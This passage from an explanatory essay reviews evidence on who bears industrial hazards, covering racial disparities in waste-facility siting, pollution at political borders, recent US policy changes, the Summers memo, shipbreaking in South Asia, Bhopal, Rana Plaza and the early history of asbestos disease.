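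The same researchers also tried a wider definition of "near", counting all the tracts within 2.5 miles of a facility. The Black share of the population in those tracts was 24.7%, against 13.6% elsewhere, according to GAO's *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste* (1995). The researchers concluded that there was no consistent national pattern. Their two counts do disagree, but one is a better measure of who lives near a facility.

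Mohai and Saha (2007), in *Racial Inequality in the Distribution of Hazardous Waste*, explained why. Counting by tract assumes that people in a facility's tract live closer to it than people in other tracts, but almost half of American hazardous-waste facilities are within a quarter of a mile of their tract's boundary. Suppose a facility is at the edge of a tract where 25% of residents are minorities, and three adjoining tracts, with the same population and just as close to the facility, are 50% minority. Counting by tract gives a minority share of 25% and puts the other three tracts in the comparison group, as if they were far from the facility. Counting everyone in the four tracts gives 44%.

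Tracts also vary in size, and the largest one with a facility covers more than 7,500 square miles, about the land area of New Jersey. Most of its residents could live a day's walk from the waste. Mohai and Saha instead found the exact locations of 608 facilities and drew circles around them. With the same facilities and census data, this method raised the measured gap in minority share from about one percentage point to 22.

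| Who counted, and whom | Area counted as near | Share near | Share elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Church of Christ, minorities | Postal district with one facility | 24% | 12% |
| Anderton, Black residents | Tract with a facility | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Anderton, Black residents | Tracts within 2.5 miles | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| Mohai and Saha, minorities | Tract with a facility | 25.4% | 24.2% |
| Mohai and Saha, minorities | Tracts mostly within 1 mile | 46.2% | 24.0% |

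An update for the church used the 2000 census to study who lived within three kilometres of a hazardous plant. *Wasted People* (Bullard, 2007) reports that minorities made up 56% of people within that distance and 30% of those farther away. According to the University of Michigan's *Report shows minorities hurt by environmental injustice*, more than nine million people lived within three kilometres, and their poverty rate was 1.5 times that of people elsewhere.

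The gap was still 11 points at 2.5 miles in Anderton's comparison, which left out rural areas, so it isn't explained just by minorities and industry both being concentrated in cities. Mohai and Saha also compared the 608 facilities with 608 random points, split between metropolitan and other areas in the same proportions. The Black and Hispanic shares of the population still predicted where facilities stood after allowing for income, poverty, education and occupation. When they counted by tract, occupation predicted where facilities stood but race did not.

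The pattern does not extend to every kind of waste. GAO sampled 295 household rubbish landfills and estimated that at about 73% of those in metropolitan counties, minorities made up a smaller share of the population within a mile than in the rest of the county. Such landfills need a lot of land, which may be easiest to find on a county's outskirts. GAO also warned that living near a site doesn't prove exposure to its chemicals, and it found almost no data on whether the neighbours' health had suffered.

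### Which came first

Been, a law professor at New York University, argued in *Locally Undesirable Land Uses in Minority Neighborhoods* (1994) that such counts could not show that anyone had chosen minority areas for these sites. Been pointed out that around one in five or six American households moves each year. A new waste site may drive out people who can afford to leave and lower the price of their homes. Poorer people then move in, along with minorities whom landlords and lenders keep out of better areas. A map drawn twenty years later would look the same whether these groups lived there before the facility opened or moved in afterward.

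The remedy depends on the cause. If firms choose weak neighbourhoods for their plants, fairer siting rules would help. If the housing market determines who lives near plants, even a fair distribution of sites would become unequal again, and laws against housing discrimination might do more good.

Vicki Been used two earlier studies to test whether unfair siting or later market changes explain who lives near waste sites. At GAO's four landfills, the Black share of the local population was already 1.6 to 3.3 times the state's when the sites were chosen. It later fell at all four, by about a third at two of them, which supports unfair siting and counts against the market explanation. Ten waste sites in Houston opened in areas that were somewhat poorer and more heavily Black than average, but poverty and the Black share then rose and house values fell, as the market explanation would predict.

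The findings of later studies differed by method. National studies that counted residents by census tract, including one by Been and Francis Gupta in 1997, found little evidence that facilities were placed in minority areas or that minorities moved in afterwards. Manuel Pastor, Jim Sadd and John Hipp (2001) measured distances from facilities in Los Angeles and found that facilities went to areas where minorities already lived, particularly areas whose ethnic make-up was changing. They found less evidence that minorities moved in afterwards.

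Mohai and Saha (2015), in *Which came first, people or pollution?*, did the same for the whole country. For 319 facilities that opened between 1966 and 1995, they used the nearest census to identify who lived within three kilometres at the time. In all six five-year periods, the white share was lower near the new facilities than elsewhere. The gap widened after the facilities opened, as Been's theory predicts, but for most periods, census data from a decade or two earlier showed that white residents had already been leaving before the facilities opened. Counting the same facilities by census tract instead of by distance made nearly all of these patterns disappear.

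Data of this kind can establish the order of events, and the evidence now favours siting decisions over residents' later moves as the explanation. It is much weaker evidence of motive. Mohai and Saha consider three possible motives. Firms may want cheap land, they may expect less opposition, or they may discriminate by race, either directly or by building where earlier officials zoned land for industry beside segregated neighbourhoods. House values predicted siting only after 1980, so cheap land is at most a partial explanation.

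The evidence that race mattered separately is more mixed than their conclusion suggests. Once they controlled for occupation, education and house values, a larger Black population made a facility more likely in only two of the six periods, 1976–1980 and 1981–1985. A larger Hispanic share did so in four periods, and neither did in 1971–1975. A larger share of professionals and managers made a facility less likely in four periods, which fits the idea that firms avoided people who could fight back.

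### Where firms expected resistance

James Hamilton, an economist at Duke University, tested that idea in 1993. He used a 1987 survey in which hazardous-waste firms reported whether they planned to add capacity, and took voter turnout as a sign of how readily a county's residents would organize against the firms. Firms were less likely to plan an expansion where more people voted. When he accounted for turnout and other factors, race and income did not predict planned expansions.

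This is the best evidence in the siting dispute for the power version of the claim, because it measures residents' ability to oppose a plant instead of inferring it from their race. It also shows why the question should not be framed as a choice between race and politics. If minorities vote less because of poverty or past exclusion, firms that consider only expected opposition will still build near them.

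Hamilton also found that firms were less likely to plan capacity cuts in counties with larger minority populations. That raises a problem for the 2015 study, which covered only facilities still operating in 1999. If facilities in white areas closed sooner, the remaining ones would make the original choice of sites look more unequal than it was. But Hamilton's data were for whole counties, and firms may have kept capacity there for other reasons, such as nearby customers.

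### Accidents and smoke

Deciding where to put a hazard is separate from deciding how much to invest in its safety afterward. The best-known American study of safety investment covers chemical accidents. Since 1999, plants that hold large amounts of the most dangerous chemicals have had to file plans with the EPA listing their serious accidents over the previous five years, under a law Congress passed after the Bhopal disaster in India. In *Environmental justice* (2004), Michael Elliott and colleagues combined about 15,000 of these plans with census data for the surrounding counties.

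In one study, larger plants with more dangerous chemicals tended to be in counties with larger Black populations, higher median incomes and wider inequality. Adjusted for the plants' size and chemicals, the odds of an accident were 1.9 times as high in heavily Black counties as elsewhere, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.4. A plant with a 5% chance of an accident elsewhere would have about a 9% chance in a heavily Black county.

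Under the earlier model, we would expect this if r were lower around those plants because the neighbours were less likely to sue or bring in an inspector. But Elliott and colleagues did not measure lawsuits, inspections or spending on safety, and older equipment could produce the same result. The plants also reported their own accidents, though under-reporting would have to be more common in white counties to explain the gap. Counties are much larger than census tracts, so the data cannot show that the Black residents lived near the plant.

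Fine particles are tiny specks of soot and other pollutants that lodge in the lungs. Wind carries them across whole regions, so they come closer to the smog that Beck called democratic. Black Americans still breathe more of them than white Americans do, but the gap has narrowed since 2000. To find out why it narrowed, Janet Currie, John Voorheis and Reed Walker (2023) linked individual census records to satellite-based estimates of pollution in *What Caused Racial Disparities in Particulate Exposure to Fall?* Differences in income and other household characteristics explained little of the gap.

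They attributed more than 60% of the narrowing to the Clean Air Act. In 2005 the EPA began to enforce a national limit on fine particles, and places above the limit had to cut their pollution. Black people were more likely to live in those places, so a rule that took no account of race helped them most. The limit protected people near the dirtiest plants even though they had not become more powerful, because it applied wherever the air was bad, whether or not anyone had complained.

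### Pollution at the border

Borders offer a cleaner test of the effect of victims' power, because smoke and dirty water can harm people who have no vote where the pollution is produced. A governor answers to people on one side of a state line but not to those just across it, even if the two groups are equally rich and of the same race. If officials are stricter when the victims can vote them out, pollution should be worse where it is about to cross a border.

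In *Gone with the Wind*, James Monogan, David Konisky and Neal Woods (2017) compared the locations of major American air polluters with those of industrial sites for which wind direction did not matter. The air polluters were significantly more likely to be near their state's downwind border, and the pattern was strongest for plants that emitted toxic chemicals. Rivers and railways along state lines are unlikely to explain the difference, because they should attract both kinds of site.

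In *"Optimal" Pollution Abatement* (2004), Wayne Gray and Ronald Shadbegian studied about 300 pulp and paper mills from 1985 to 1997 and estimated how much each mill's pollution fell as the harm to people nearby rose. Harm to people in another state counted about half as much as harm to people in the mill's own state. Out-of-state harm counted for more if the neighbouring state's members of Congress were strongly pro-environment, which again suggests that political power matters. However, mills with more nonwhite neighbours polluted less.

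Plants near borders might differ from other plants in ways that researchers cannot see. Brazil often splits its counties, so researchers can reduce this problem by comparing the same stretch of river before and after a border moves. Molly Lipscomb and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak (2017) did this in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, using about 9,000 readings from 321 monitoring stations. Pollution rose by a little over 2% for each kilometre closer a river came to the point where it left a county. Creating more counties did not make rivers dirtier overall, perhaps because new county governments also had more money for cleaning up.

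Chinese officials answer to their superiors rather than to local voters. In 2001 the central government ordered the provinces to cut water pollution. *Polluting Thy Neighbor*, by Hongbin Cai, Yuyu Chen and Qing Gong (2016), found that the most downstream county in a province then had up to 20% more water-polluting activity than otherwise similar counties. The government later tied officials' promotion to water quality at provincial borders. Matthew Kahn, Pei Li and Daxuan Zhao (2015) found that the targeted pollutants then declined there, but heavy metals, which the policy did not target, did not.

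A water monitor detects only pollution that enters the river above it, so an official who wants a good reading has reason to be strict with factories just upstream but not with those just downstream. In *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (2020), Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and Bing Zhang found that polluting factories just upstream emitted at least 57% less of the main pollutant officials tracked than those just downstream, and their productivity was at least 24% lower. The difference appeared only after the government linked promotion to the readings, and it came mostly from cities whose leaders still had a chance of promotion.

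People living just below a monitor get less protection than those just above it because no one with power over the official sees the harm they suffer, not because they are poorer or weaker. The drop in productivity also shows that the care was expensive, which helps explain why officials asked for it only where monitors would detect the results.

### American policy since 2025

In 1987 the United Church of Christ asked for a presidential order on race and hazardous waste and an EPA office to work on the issue. The EPA set up an office in 1992, and President Clinton signed an order in 1994 that told federal agencies to address unequal environmental harm to minorities and the poor. President Trump revoked the order on 21 January 2025, and that March the EPA announced that it would close its environmental justice offices. The agency had already taken down EJScreen, a public online tool for comparing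 pollution and population by neighbourhood, though outside researchers put up copies.

In December 2025 the Justice Department also withdrew its rules barring federally funded bodies from practices that harm one race more than another, even when intent isn't proven. This matters for siting because nearly all the evidence is about effects, and officials can usually give a reason for choosing a site that is unrelated to race, as in Warren County.

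The EPA's rules on chemical accidents have changed with each president. The agency tightened them in 2017, repealed most of the changes in 2019 and tightened them again in 2024. The 2024 version required some refineries and chemical makers to study safer methods. It also required an outside audit after an accident. Companies had until 2027 to meet most of the new requirements. In March 2025 the EPA said it would reconsider the rule, and in 2026 it proposed to drop or narrow much of what it had added in 2024. A company that expects the next president to reverse a rule has good reason to delay spending money to comply with it.

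According to the EPA, about 131 million people live within three miles of a plant that these rules cover. Of those, 20 million (15%) are Black and 32 million (24%) are Hispanic, compared with about 12% and 19% of the whole population. The gaps are much smaller than for hazardous-waste facilities, because the rules also cover water-treatment works, cold stores and farm suppliers in every part of the country.

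In July 2025 President Trump gave dozens of chemical plants two more years to meet limits on toxic emissions that the EPA had set in 2024. The agency had estimated that the limits would cut the number of people with a raised risk of cancer near such plants by 96%.

Some states instead limit new polluting facilities in poor and minority communities. A 2020 New Jersey law requires regulators to refuse a permit for a new incinerator, landfill or other major polluter if it would add to an unequal burden on such a community, unless the facility serves a compelling public need there. For existing facilities, regulators can only attach conditions to the permit.

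## Sending hazardous work to poorer countries

A firm that faces strict rules at home can sometimes move its most dangerous work to a country with weaker rules and lower wages. The people at risk there don't vote in the firm's home country and can rarely sue in its courts. They are distant from the decision-makers and politically weak, and harming them costs the firm little, so all three versions of the claim about victims predict low spending on their safety.

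### The Summers memo

Some economists have argued that moving such work is a good thing. Summers (1991), in *The Lawrence Summers Memo*, asked colleagues at the World Bank, where he was chief economist, whether it should encourage more "dirty" industry to move to poor countries. The memo gave three reasons:

- Pollution that makes people ill costs them earnings, so the same illness costs least where wages are lowest.
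- The first units of pollution probably do little damage, so thinly populated countries with clean air have room for more.
- People care more about a clean environment as they get richer. A tiny added risk of prostate cancer matters less where a fifth of children die before the age of five.

The memo called the logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable". After it leaked, its defenders said it was a spoof, a claim Mokhiber and Weissman (1999) scorned in *Memo Misfire*. Even if it was a joke, its first argument follows from an ordinary way of counting costs.

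The earlier model shows how much that argument could change a firm's spending on safety. American regulators value a prevented death at up to $13.7m. If the value falls in proportion to income, it is about $460,000 in a country with a thirtieth of American income. If a plant's expected deaths count as $100m of harm in the United States, the same number of deaths would count as $3.3m in the poorer country. With c at $10m, the firm would spend $23m on safety in the United States and nothing in the poorer country, even if it paid for all the harm in both.

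Economists call a change efficient if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never pay that compensation. Someone living near a waste site who understood the risk and accepted money for it might be better off. But the fee for taking in waste usually goes to a landowner, an importer or an official, and the people living nearby may not know what the waste contains. José Lutzenberger, then Brazil's environment secretary, told Summers that the reasoning was "perfectly logical but totally insane".

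The memo's answer was that moral objections of this kind could be turned against every World Bank proposal for freer trade. That is a fair reply to someone who objects to poor people taking dangerous jobs for pay, but a poor one to the point about consent, because ordinary trade has a willing buyer and a willing seller, and the people living beside a dump are neither. Later research has also weakened the second argument for at least one pollutant, finding that the risk of heart disease from fine particles rises fastest at low concentrations and then levels off.

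### Do strict rules drive industry abroad?

Early studies of "pollution havens", countries that attract industry through weak environmental rules, found little effect. Adam Jaffe and colleagues concluded in a 1995 review that American environmental rules had made little measurable difference to trade or to where firms built plants. Compliance made up only a small share of most industries' total costs, so wages, transport and customers mattered more.

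Later researchers tracked the same industries or firms as the rules changed, and found more evidence that regulation shifted production abroad. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008) showed that the American industries whose pollution-control costs rose most between 1977 and 1986 also had the largest increases in net imports from Canada and Mexico. Rema Hanna (2010) estimated that the Clean Air Act led regulated American multinationals to raise their foreign output by 9%, though not disproportionately in developing countries.

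The clearest case is the recycling of used car batteries. The United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009, and lead levels fell near American battery recycling plants. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen (2022) found that exports of used batteries to Mexico then rose, and that the health of babies born within two miles of Mexican recycling plants worsened relative to that of babies born slightly farther away. Strict rules seem to push work abroad mainly where compliance is expensive and the material is easy to ship.

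### How a ship reaches the beach

Old ships are even easier to move, because they can sail to where workers will take them apart. The NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Platform publishes list of ships dismantled worldwide in 2025* (2026) reports that 85% of the tonnage scrapped that year ended up on three beaches, in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. The Platform is a coalition that campaigns against breaking ships on beaches, but its yearly count is the most widely used.

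A ship usually gets there in four steps:

1. The owner sells the ship to a cash buyer, a company that specializes in ships at the end of their lives and sells them on to the yards. The original owner then has no contract with the yard, and the workers may never learn what oil, gas or asbestos is on board.
2. The cash buyer registers the ship in a country that supervises shipping lightly, such as Comoros, Palau or St Kitts and Nevis. Rules that apply to a ship because of its flag stop applying.
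3. At high tide, a crew drives the ship onto a mudflat. During the beaching of the gas carrier *Seapeak Asia* in Bangladesh, the ship struck and killed two workers at night, according to a colleague who saw it. Leaking oil and heavy metals are hard to contain on tidal mud, and heavy cranes and ambulances cannot easily cross it.
4. Workers cut the hull apart with gas torches and let large pieces fall. The torches can ignite leftover oil or gas, as in a tank explosion that injured eight people on the *Banglar Jyoti*. Closed tanks can fill with poisonous gas, and old insulation releases asbestos dust.

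Human Rights Watch traced a ship that reached Chittagong, Bangladesh's main port, in July 2021 and exploded about a month later, injuring a worker named Biplob. The company that had owned it, the port it left from and the scrap dealers who sold it to the yard all escaped liability.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ships dismantled worldwide | 409 | 321 |
| Ships dismantled in South Asia | 255 | 214 |
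| Reported deaths in South Asia | 9 | 11 |
| Reported injuries in South Asia | 45 | 62 |
| Reported deaths per 100 ships | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The 2024 figures come from the NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Platform publishes list of ships dismantled worldwide in 2024* (2025). The change between the two years is too small to mean much, and none of the figures include workers who fall ill years later.

Regulated yards differ less in safety from the beaches than campaigners suggest. Türkiye took 49 ships for scrapping in 2025, according to The Maritime Executive's *NGO Shipbreaking Platform Reports on 2025 and Calls for More Regulation*. Its yards had three fatal accidents in the months before February 2026, one of them at a yard the EU had approved. If each killed one person, that is roughly six deaths per 100 ships, about the same as on the beaches. Turkish deaths are probably better reported than deaths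 on the beaches, though, and three accidents could be chance.

Owners choose the beaches mainly for the price. In 2025, brokers quoted around $430 per ton of a ship's empty weight in Bangladesh and around $270 in Türkiye, a difference of $3.2m for a ship of 20,000 tons. Only part of this difference comes from saving on safety. South Asian mills also roll ship plate directly into construction bars, and local traders buy everything from engines to furniture, so a careful yard in Bangladesh might still outbid a Turkish one. Unlike in the waste trade in the Summers memo, the poorer country pays for the hazard, and its workers are compensated only through their wages, if at all.

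### Who answers for the ship

Three sets of rules assign responsibility to different parties.

| Rule | Who has to act | Usual way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Convention on hazardous waste (1989) | The exporting country, which needs the importing country's consent. Since 2019 an amendment has barred most rich countries from exporting such waste to poorer ones | Sell the ship as a working vessel and call it scrap only after it has left |
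| EU Ship Recycling Regulation (2013) | The owner of any ship with an EU flag, who must use a yard on an approved list | Change the flag |
| Hong Kong Convention (2009, in force since June 2025) | The flag country, which checks the list of hazardous materials on board, and the yard's country, which authorizes yards | Choose a flag and a yard whose governments check little |

The *Seapeak Asia* shows how the second of these fails. It flew the Spanish flag until September 2025, then the Bahamian flag, and in December switched to that of St Kitts and Nevis. Under the Spanish flag, it could have been scrapped only at a yard on the EU list. By March 2026 the list had 41 yards, with 30 in Europe, 10 in Türkiye and one in the United States, according to EU Reporter's *Ship recycling update to European List includes Germany's first facility* (2026).

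Prosecutors can still sometimes punish the shipowner. Norway's economic crime unit fined Altera Infrastructure 8 million kroner, about $800,000, for beaching two ships in India. If the ships weighed around 20,000 tons each, the fine was an eighth of what the company could have gained from the higher price, even without counting the chance of never being caught.

The Hong Kong Convention applies more widely but requires less of the countries where owners are based. Ahmed (2026), in *HKC and Basel*, notes that complying with either the Hong Kong or the Basel Convention doesn't automatically satisfy the other, and that governments have tried and failed since 2010 to settle how the two fit together. Bangladesh has decided to apply both at once, which its shipbreakers oppose (Eco-Business, *Bangladesh shipbreaking industry opposes stricter environmental standards*).

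There is little sign that yards became safer in the convention's first year. By August 2026 Bangladesh had certified 23 of its 31 yards as "green". On 14 August, nine people died on the gas carrier *Rasi* at Ferdous Steel, one of the certified yards. IANS's *Rising accident rate exposes Bangladesh claim of 'green' shipbreaking yards* (2026) attributes the deaths to hydrogen sulphide in a closed tank. One of the dead was 17. Schuler's *Nine Workers Killed at Hong Kong Convention-Certified Shipbreaking Yard in Bangladesh* (2026) reports that inspectors had started legal action against the yard a month earlier over repeated safety failures.

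A Bangladeshi labour institute counted 84 accidents and 15 deaths between the convention's start and the day of the *Rasi* disaster. Nine of those deaths happened on the last day, so the total is little evidence of a trend. Accidents at certified yards don't prove that certification is useless, since three-quarters of the yards now have it. But inspectors had known about the problems at Ferdous Steel, and the yard was still operating.

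The European Union is arguing about whether to approve two yards at Alang in India that use beaching. The European Commission inspected them and found that they met its rules. *EU Parliament objects inclusion of two Indian ship recycling facilities* (Silva, 2026) reports that the European Parliament voted to object on 25 November 2026. The other EU institutions could still approve the yards.

A group's position on approving the yards doesn't show whether it is on the workers' side. Shipowners want the yards approved, but so does IndustriALL, a global federation that includes shipbreaking unions, which argued in *Fair recognition for progress in Indian yards* (2026) that the EU should recognize improvements made there. The opponents include Europe's recycling industry, which competes for the same scrap. Keeping the yards off the list protects workers only if the ships then go somewhere safer,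 and owners can still change a ship's flag and send it to a more dangerous beach.

### Bhopal and Institute

Shipowners sell the hazard and leave, but Union Carbide, an American chemical company, kept a majority stake in its plant at Bhopal in central India, so Bhopal offers a closer comparison between countries. The plant made pesticides from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into an MIC tank and set off a violent reaction. More than 40 tons escaped, according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), and the gas spread over nearby shantytowns.

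Close to 2,000 people died within a short time, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard handbook. The Indian authorities later paid compensation for more than 5,000 deaths, and campaigners put the toll above 20,000.

Union Carbide also made MIC at Institute, West Virginia, and used that unit's blueprints for the Indian factory. The two plants differed much more in how they were run. Managers at Bhopal had shut down the unit that kept the MIC cold, and a flare that should have burned off escaping gas was out of service for repairs. Bloch (2017) reports that the alarms failed and that none of the equipment for containing a release worked. Engineers writing for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers add that the Indian subsidiary had built the vent pipes from cheaper carbon steel, against the approved design. The New York Times reported in 1985 that the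 Institute plant used computers to detect leaks, while workers at Bhopal relied partly on their eyes watering.

The Institute plant was not especially safe, however. According to *Rethinking Bhopal*, managers there received an internal survey in September 1984 warning that leaking cooling water could start a runaway reaction in an MIC tank. The Environmental Protection Agency counted 28 MIC leaks at the plant in the five years before Bhopal. Union Carbide closed the MIC unit after the disaster, improved it and restarted it in 1985. That August another pesticide ingredient leaked from the plant and sent about 135 people to hospital. Institute is a largely Black community, so the Americans nearest the hazard weren't a privileged group either.

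Responsibility for the state of the Bhopal plant is still disputed. Union Carbide owned 50.9% of the subsidiary and said that Indian managers ran it. India's government had pressed for local production and staff, and state officials had let people settle beside the fence. Critics reply that the parent company supplied the design and influenced the budget, and that its inspectors had listed serious hazards in 1982. If Union Carbide was right, the weaker safeguards reflect the priorities of Indian managers and officials. That would still fit the argument that investment in safety depends on who bears the risk, since the people in the shantytowns had little power over those managers and officials.

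Union Carbide also maintained that a disgruntled worker had deliberately put water into the tank. Others think that water from routine pipe cleaning got past leaking valves. How the water got in matters less for this comparison than for blame, because refrigeration, alarms and a working flare are meant to limit a reaction whatever starts it.

The cost to Union Carbide was low. In 1986 an American judge sent the victims' lawsuits to India at the company's request. India's government had sought $3.3bn, but in 1989 it settled for $470m, about $800 for each of the more than 570,000 people who eventually received an award. The company's share price rose on the news. In 2010 the Center for Public Integrity reported that an Indian court had sentenced seven former executives of the subsidiary to two years in prison.

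Both countries changed their laws quickly. India passed a general environmental protection act in 1986, and its Supreme Court soon ruled that firms running hazardous plants must pay for any harm, even if they had been careful. That same year the United States, where nobody had died, gave communities the right to know which chemicals nearby plants held, and it later required the accident plans described above. American legislators were responding to a danger their own voters might face. But the Institute plant, under new owners, kept storing large amounts of MIC until 2011, even after an explosion killed two workers there in 2008.

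### Rana Plaza and the Accord

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka in Bangladesh, collapsed and killed 1,134 people, most of them garment workers making clothes for foreign brands. Cracks had appeared in the walls the day before. A bank on a lower floor sent its staff home and the shops stayed shut, but the garment factories upstairs ordered their workers back in.

This is about as close as real events come to a test in which only the victims differ, since everyone in the building faced the same danger. But closing would have cost some employers more than others. A bank branch loses little in a day, while a factory that misses a delivery can lose its customer. Factory managers also reportedly threatened to withhold pay, a threat that works only on people who can't afford to lose it.

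Within weeks, a group of mostly European brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with trade unions. It committed them to five years of independent inspections and repairs at their suppliers, and it was legally binding, so a union could take a brand to arbitration. Unions did so twice, and one brand agreed in 2018 to pay $2.3m towards repairs. Several American retailers refused to sign because of the unions' role and the binding arbitration, according to Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*. They instead formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had 29 members and weaker commitments. A supplier that failed the Alliance's programme still lost all 29 members as customers, and the Alliance suspended 179 factories.

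Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, used national labour surveys to estimate the effects on workers. They compared garment workers with other workers, in exporting districts and elsewhere, before and after the collapse. Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect, and wages rose by about 10%. The wage increase is the opposite of what the theory of compensating differentials predicts, which is that safer jobs pay less. But it can't be credited to the safety programmes alone, because the government also raised the industry's minimum wage in December 2013.

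The wage result also depends on the comparison group. An earlier version of the study, *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020), compared garment workers with a weighted mix of other industries. It found that working conditions improved by 0.45 standard deviations, but that women's wages, after an initial rise, were 20% to 25% lower by 2016 than they would otherwise have been. The finding on working conditions is therefore much more secure than the finding on wages.

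Boudreau's evidence is narrower but stronger, because it comes from a randomized trial. Bangladesh had required factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers, but many had them only on paper. In 2017 and 2018 the Alliance trained and closely monitored the committees in 41 randomly chosen factories, with 43 others due to receive the same program later.

| Outcome | Effect of enforcing the committee law |
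|---|---|
| Compliance with the law | up 0.22 standard deviations |
| Observed safety conditions and awareness | up 0.16 standard deviations |
| Share of workers visiting the factory clinic | down 15–16% |
| Injuries in official registers | up slightly, mostly minor ones |
| Wages and employment | no detectable harm |

The last two injury measures moved in opposite directions, as one would expect from Morantz's work on coal mines if committees made workers more willing to report injuries. The safety gains were small and came mostly from well-managed factories. In badly managed ones, safety did not improve and workers became less satisfied with their jobs. By the third visit, the safety gain was no longer statistically significant. Nobody died at the factories during the trial, so it can't show whether committees prevent deaths.

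Boudreau found that the committees worked mainly by passing information between workers and managers, and found little sign that they gave workers more bargaining power. Foreign buyers supplied the pressure to run the committees properly. On this evidence, workers can become somewhat safer without gaining power, as long as someone else has a reason to insist on safety measures.

### Why foreign brands acted

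The garment workers' identity can't explain why the brands acted in 2013, because it hadn't changed. Unions had proposed a binding safety agreement in 2011, but large retailers rejected it as too expensive. Most brands still did not sign after a fire at the Tazreen factory killed at least 112 garment workers in November 2012. The workers killed at Rana Plaza in 2013 were just as poor and had no more influence over European retailers, but there were about ten times as many of them, and television crews and activists found the brands' labels in the rubble.

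Reputation is the better explanation, and it fits the cost version of the claim. Customers who had never thought about Bangladesh could now punish a particular company. The pattern of signatures also fits this explanation. The American retailers who refused to sign the Accord set up a programme they could show to customers, but left out the part that could have led to legal claims.

The brands had a reason to act, but Bossavie and colleagues report that factories financed most of the repairs themselves while buyers pressed them for lower prices. Some factories raised workers' production targets to cover the cost, and some closed. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Bangladesh's garment workers and the problem of unintended consequences* reports that the attention after the collapse led multinationals to move operations out of Bangladesh, but total garment employment did not noticeably fall.

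Reputation also protects workers only if outsiders can connect them to a brand. The Accord and the Alliance together covered 60–70% of the garment sector and left the rest to the government. Many of the other factories were small subcontractors with generally worse conditions, often in buildings never designed for industry. Shipowners are even harder to embarrass, because few people who buy goods carried by sea know which ship carried them, and by the time a worker dies on the beach, the ship may have had a new owner and two new flags.

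## Asbestos and diseases that appear decades later

A shipbreaker who breathes asbestos dust from an old engine room will probably have no symptoms for twenty years or more. By then he may have worked in a dozen yards, and nobody is likely to trace his illness to one ship. If a firm's safety spending depends on the share of the harm that the firm itself bears, it will probably spend very little on preventing diseases that develop this slowly.

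Asbestos is the best-documented slow-acting hazard because lawsuits forced companies to hand over their letters and memos. These documents show what executives knew, when they knew it and why they kept quiet, whereas death rates can show only that a trade kills people. But the documents are a biased sample, because plaintiffs' lawyers looked for the most damaging pages and companies that nobody sued never had to open their files.

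### How asbestos causes disease

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into fine, strong fibres and do not burn, so manufacturers put it in insulation, cement, textiles and brakes. The finest fibres float deep into the lungs. Cells called macrophages try to swallow them, but many fibres are longer than the cell. The cells then leak enzymes and reactive oxygen, which injure the tissue around them for years. Three main diseases can follow:

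- Asbestosis is scarring that stiffens the lungs until the patient struggles to breathe. It usually follows heavy exposure and can get worse after the exposure ends.
- Lung cancer can develop as damaged cells keep dividing and collect mutations. Smoking multiplies the risk. Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman reported in 1979 that, compared with non-smokers who had never worked with asbestos, the death rate was about 5 times as high for non-smoking asbestos workers, 11 times for other smokers and 53 times for asbestos workers who smoked.
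- Mesothelioma is a cancer of the membrane around the lungs or the abdomen. Asbestos causes most cases, a brief exposure can be enough, and most patients die within about a year of diagnosis.

*Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers* (Peto, Seidman and Selikoff, 1982) studied 17,800 members of the North American insulation workers' union between 1967 and 1979. Lung cancer was about four times as common as expected, and 236 members developed mesothelioma by the age of 80. The death rate from mesothelioma rose roughly as b·t^3.2, where t is the number of years since a worker first handled asbestos and b is larger for heavier exposure. On that formula, a worker's yearly risk is 84 times as high 40 years after starting as it was after 10, so a manager who checks on the workforce after ten years will find almost no mesothelioma.

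These diseases usually appear 20 to 50 years after exposure, which is longer than most managers stay in a job. In the earlier model, a dollar due in 30 years cost the firm only 13 cents, and a manager who expects to retire in five years has reason to give it even less weight.

The delay also misled investigators who were looking for disease. During the Second World War, the US Navy and the Maritime Commission examined workers at four shipyards. They found three cases of asbestosis among the pipe insulators and concluded that the work was safe below a certain level of dust. But most of the workers had been exposed for less than five years, as *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* (2017) points out, so the disease had hardly had time to appear. Philip Drinker, the commission's health consultant, admitted that in the rush to build ships "often we must condone practices that we would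 not accept in peacetime".

### What the companies knew

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. In 1906 the London doctor Montague Murray told a government committee about a patient who had been the last survivor of ten men in one workroom. Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, wrote in 1918 that American life insurers generally refused to cover asbestos workers.

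Henry Ward Johns, whose company became Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos firm, also died in 1898. Doctors now believe he had asbestosis, according to the wiki SourceWatch. Under the exposure version of the claim, a company whose founder died from its product should have been among the first to take precautions, but in 1898 hardly anyone could have told the directors what had killed him.

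The medical evidence became much stronger after Nellie Kershaw, who spun asbestos in Rochdale in northern England, died in 1924 at the age of 33. A pathologist, William Cooke, found asbestos in her lungs and published the case. In 1930 the government doctor E. R. A. Merewether and the engineer C. W. Price reported that 95 of 363 British asbestos textile workers had scarred lungs, including about four in five of those with 20 years in the trade. Within about a year the government ordered factories to extract the dust and made asbestosis a disease that employers had to compensate. Textile workers with little money or influence had won a safety law quickly, but its protection was weak, because the rules left out most people who installed insulation and inspectors prosecuted only two firms before 1968.

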